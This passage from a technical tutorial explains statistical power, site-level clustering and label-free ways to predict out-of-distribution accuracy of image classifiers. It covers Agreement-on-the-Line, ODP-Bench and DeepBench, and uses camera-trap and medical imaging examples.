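The team can estimate $d$ from its validation cameras. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend this for language tasks. On one question-answering benchmark, they found that agreement between models on validation data correlated at 0.99 with their agreement on test data, but both sets came from the same source. Models tend to disagree more on shifted data, so the estimate should come from cameras outside the training set.

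A small test also exaggerates the gains it detects, as Card and colleagues warn. Suppose a method has a true gain of two points, and the team tests it on 200 images with $d$ at 10%. Exactly one of the two models will be right on about 20 images, and the new method must be right on at least 15 of those for the difference to be significant under an exact version of McNemar's test. The measured gain would then be at least five points, more than twice the true one. The team would get such a result about one time in eight.

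Many published papers use test sets too small to support the differences in accuracy they report. Christodoulou and colleagues examined 126 medical imaging classification papers from a 2023 conference. The median difference in accuracy was one point, and the median test set had 500 images. They calculate that supporting a one-point lead would take a test set at least eight times as large. Only 13% of the papers attempted a significance test.

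Images are often easier to get than labels, and comparing two models requires labels for only some of the images. When the models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. The team can therefore run both models on 2,000 unlabelled photographs and label only those on which the answers differ. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the photographs, and both are wrong in different ways on another 4%, the team needs 280 labels instead of 2,000. The annotators shouldn't know which model gave which answer. These labels measure the difference in accuracy between the models but not the accuracy of either one, which still requires labelling a random sample.

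### Why images from one site count for less than their number

The calculations so far treat every image as an independent test, but photographs from one camera share a background and often show the same few animals. A fox that stays near the camera can appear in 20 photographs, and a model that misses it in one will probably miss it in the others.

A standard correction divides the number of images by

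$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of images per site and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two images from the same site. With 1,000 images from five cameras and an invented $\rho$ of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, which leaves the equivalent of 91 independent images. However many photographs the team takes at those five cameras, the equivalent number can't exceed 5/0.05, or 100. More cameras would help much more than more photographs. (For a comparison, $\rho$ describes the difference between the two models' results. It is probably smaller than the correlation for one model's accuracy, because a difficult site is difficult for both.)

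A simpler approach is to treat each camera as one observation. Here are invented results for the five reserved cameras, with 200 images each:

| Camera | Only the new method right | Only the baseline right | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | +6.0 |
| B | 13 | 7 | +3.0 |
| C | 12 | 8 | +2.0 |
| D | 9 | 11 | −1.0 |
| E | 15 | 5 | +5.0 |
| All | 65 | 35 | +3.0 |

If all 1,000 images were independent, the gain of 3.0 points would have a 95% interval of about ±2.0 and would be clearly significant. But the gains at the five cameras have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and an interval based on that spread is ±3.4, so the average gain at new cameras could be zero. Most of the extra width comes from estimating the spread from only five cameras. The method didn't help at camera D, although a difference of two images could easily be chance.

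With one reserved hospital, as in Camelyon17, there is no spread to measure.

These formulas don't cover scores such as macro F1, or sites of very different sizes. Card and colleagues suggest simulation for cases without a simple formula. The team testing the method assumes a plausible gain and amount of disagreement, generates thousands of artificial test results from them, and runs the planned significance test on each. The power is the share of results in which the test detects the gain. The same simulation can include differences between sites.

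### Agreement-on-the-line

Unlabelled images from a new site may still help to predict accuracy there. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when networks show accuracy on the line, the agreement between pairs of networks falls on nearly the same line. Agreement is the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, so it needs no labels. The method works as follows:

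1. Train at least three networks and measure each one's accuracy on labelled ID images.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the ID images and on the unlabelled OOD images.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line through the pairs, with slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

4. Check how well the line fits. If the pairs are widely scattered, accuracy probably isn't on a line either, and the prediction is unreliable.
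5. Put each network's ID accuracy into the same equation to predict its OOD accuracy.

Suppose three networks have ID accuracies of 95%, 90% and 81%, and their agreements are as follows (all invented):

| Pair | ID agreement (%) | OOD agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 91.0 | 78.0 |
| First and third | 82.0 | 66.7 |
| Second and third | 80.0 | 64.6 |

On the probit scale, the first row's pair is 1.34 and 0.77, and the last row's is 0.84 and 0.37. The line through the three pairs has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. The first network's 95% is 1.645 in probits, and 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.3 is 1.016, or an OOD accuracy of 84.5%. The predictions for the other two networks are 76.6% and 65.6%. Three pairs are too few to check the fit. Baek and colleagues show that networks saved at different points in one training run can supply more pairs, with slightly larger errors.

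A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own OOD agreement. Write $z$ for a network's accuracy in probits, and $g$ for a pair's agreement in probits. For networks 1 and 2, it assumes

$$\frac{z^{\text{OOD}}_1+z^{\text{OOD}}_2}{2} = g^{\text{OOD}} + a\left(\frac{z^{\text{ID}}_1+z^{\text{ID}}_2}{2} - g^{\text{ID}}\right)$$

Every pair gives one such equation, and ALine-D finds the OOD accuracies that best fit all of them. The table shows its average error.

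| Shifted test set | $R^2$ of the agreement line | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a replication | 0.997 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 0.996 | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.06 |
| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.30 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.47 |

For comparison, an accuracy near 80% measured on 200 independent labelled images is off by 2.3 points on average. The prediction's error is smaller than that on three of the four test sets where the agreement line fits well, and much larger on iWildCam and Camelyon17. Checking the fit requires no labels, and a poor fit is a sign that the prediction may be unreliable. The prediction can still be inaccurate when the fit is good, as on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line was significantly steeper than the accuracy line.

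Agreement-on-the-line is more useful for estimating how far accuracy will fall at a new site than for comparing a robustness method with a baseline. The basic version puts all the networks on one line, so it always predicts that the network with higher in-distribution accuracy will also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. It would miss the improvement from a method that raises a network above the line. ALine-D could detect some of that improvement, but its equations also assume a common line.

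### Fine-tuned models that agree too much

The method works for neural networks but not for other classifiers such as random forests. It also needs networks that make different mistakes, which is a problem in fields with few labels, where most teams lightly fine-tune one pre-trained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of getting varied copies from one model: starting the last layer from random weights, shuffling the order of the training images, and training on random 10% subsets of the data.

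Only random last layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. Copies made with shuffled data or random subsets agreed nearly as often on OOD images as on ID ones, so the accuracy estimated from their agreement barely fell. For CLIP models with a retrained last layer, tested on CIFAR-10-C, the average error was still large with random last layers, at 15% of the true accuracy, but it was 37% with shuffled data and 36% with random subsets.

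Test-time adaptation can restore the agreement line on some difficult shifts. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used TENT, which adjusts a network to make its predictions on the new images more confident. On Camelyon17, the $R^2$ of the line rose from 0.15 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, the error in predicted accuracy fell from 11.99 points to 2.34.

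Adaptation seems to simplify the shift inside the network. Before adaptation, the average features of each class on noisy images pointed in a rather different direction from those on clean images, with a cosine similarity of 0.69. After TENT the similarity was 0.99, so the remaining shift mostly changed the size of the features. This is close to the condition under which Miller and colleagues proved that accuracies fall on a line. However, the prediction applies to the adapted network, and adaptation can lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that the linear relationship stayed strong even when it did, which makes the method useful for choosing adaptation settings.

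### ODP-Bench

Other predictors use the confidence or stability of a model's answers. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 29 shifted datasets, using a total of 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual performance. A correlation of 1 means the predictor ranks the models perfectly, and a negative correlation means it tends to rank worse models above better ones.

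The table shows the four predictors that did best overall. The confidence threshold (ATC) is set so that the share of ID answers above it equals ID accuracy, and the share of OOD answers above it is the predicted OOD accuracy. Stability (NI) is how often the model's answer stays the same when the image is altered. COTT compares the model's predicted classes on OOD images with the mix of classes in the ID data.

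| Shifted dataset | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Stability | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| FMoW | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert, worst group | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

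Nine of the ten predictors had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C, but none did on the two wildlife camera datasets. A hospital that used agreement to predict accuracy on Camelyon17 and chose the model with the highest prediction would probably have picked a poor one. Predictors that look reliable on the standard benchmarks can fail in medicine and ecology, where labels are hard to get.

The CheXpert result is partly due to the test's design. The worst group consists of women who are ill, so every image has the same correct label. A perfect model would predict a single class, which COTT would treat as a sign of a problem. That doesn't explain why agreement and stability failed. Both worked well when Yu and colleagues tested them on single classes of PACS, which has no strong spurious correlation. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. If several networks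 rely on the same shortcut, they can all give the same wrong answer, and each can give it consistently.

### Corruptions designed for one field

A team can also alter its own images to imitate problems it expects. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepBench, in which a language model, GPT-4o, is given a description of a field and selects the relevant image corruptions from a fixed list. The researchers queried it ten times per field and kept the majority choice. GPT-4o chose clouds for satellite images, and never chose rain for medical images or factory inspection.

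Without labels, DeepBench measures how often a corruption changes a model's answer. For an image $x$ with altered copies $c_1(x),\dots,c_K(x)$, the label-flip rate of a model $f$ is

$$\mathrm{FP}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[f(c_k(x)) \neq f(x)\big]$$

If a model answers "deer" for a photograph of a deer and for six of its eight altered copies, the flip rate is 25%. A model that answers "horse" for the original and all eight copies has a flip rate of zero, even though every answer is wrong.

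Flip rate and corruption error can also rank models differently in practice. Koddenbrock and colleagues compared CLIP with ALIGN, an image-text model from Google, on driving photographs. ALIGN's flip rate was 0.91 times CLIP's, but its average corruption error was 1.05 times CLIP's. A flip can improve accuracy when a corruption turns a wrong answer into a right one. The two scores also average over corruptions differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

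Flip rates are a better guide to which corruptions harm a given model. In a comparison of three models in six fields, the correlation between flip rate and accuracy was between −0.79 and −1.00 for each model. A survey team could use flip rates to find out that its classifier is sensitive to motion blur, then label some blurred photographs to measure how much accuracy it loses.

Someone who knows the field needs to check the choice of corruptions. The prompt to GPT-4o was for augmentations, which are meant for training, rather than faults that a camera might develop. Some of its reasons reflect this, such as choosing mirrored faces partly to make the dataset more varied. The fixed list also leaves out many changes that matter, such as a new tissue stain or a species that looks different in winter. In the "medical" test, models had to tell types of scan apart, such as mammograms and dental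 X-rays, so it provides little evidence about robustness in diagnosis.
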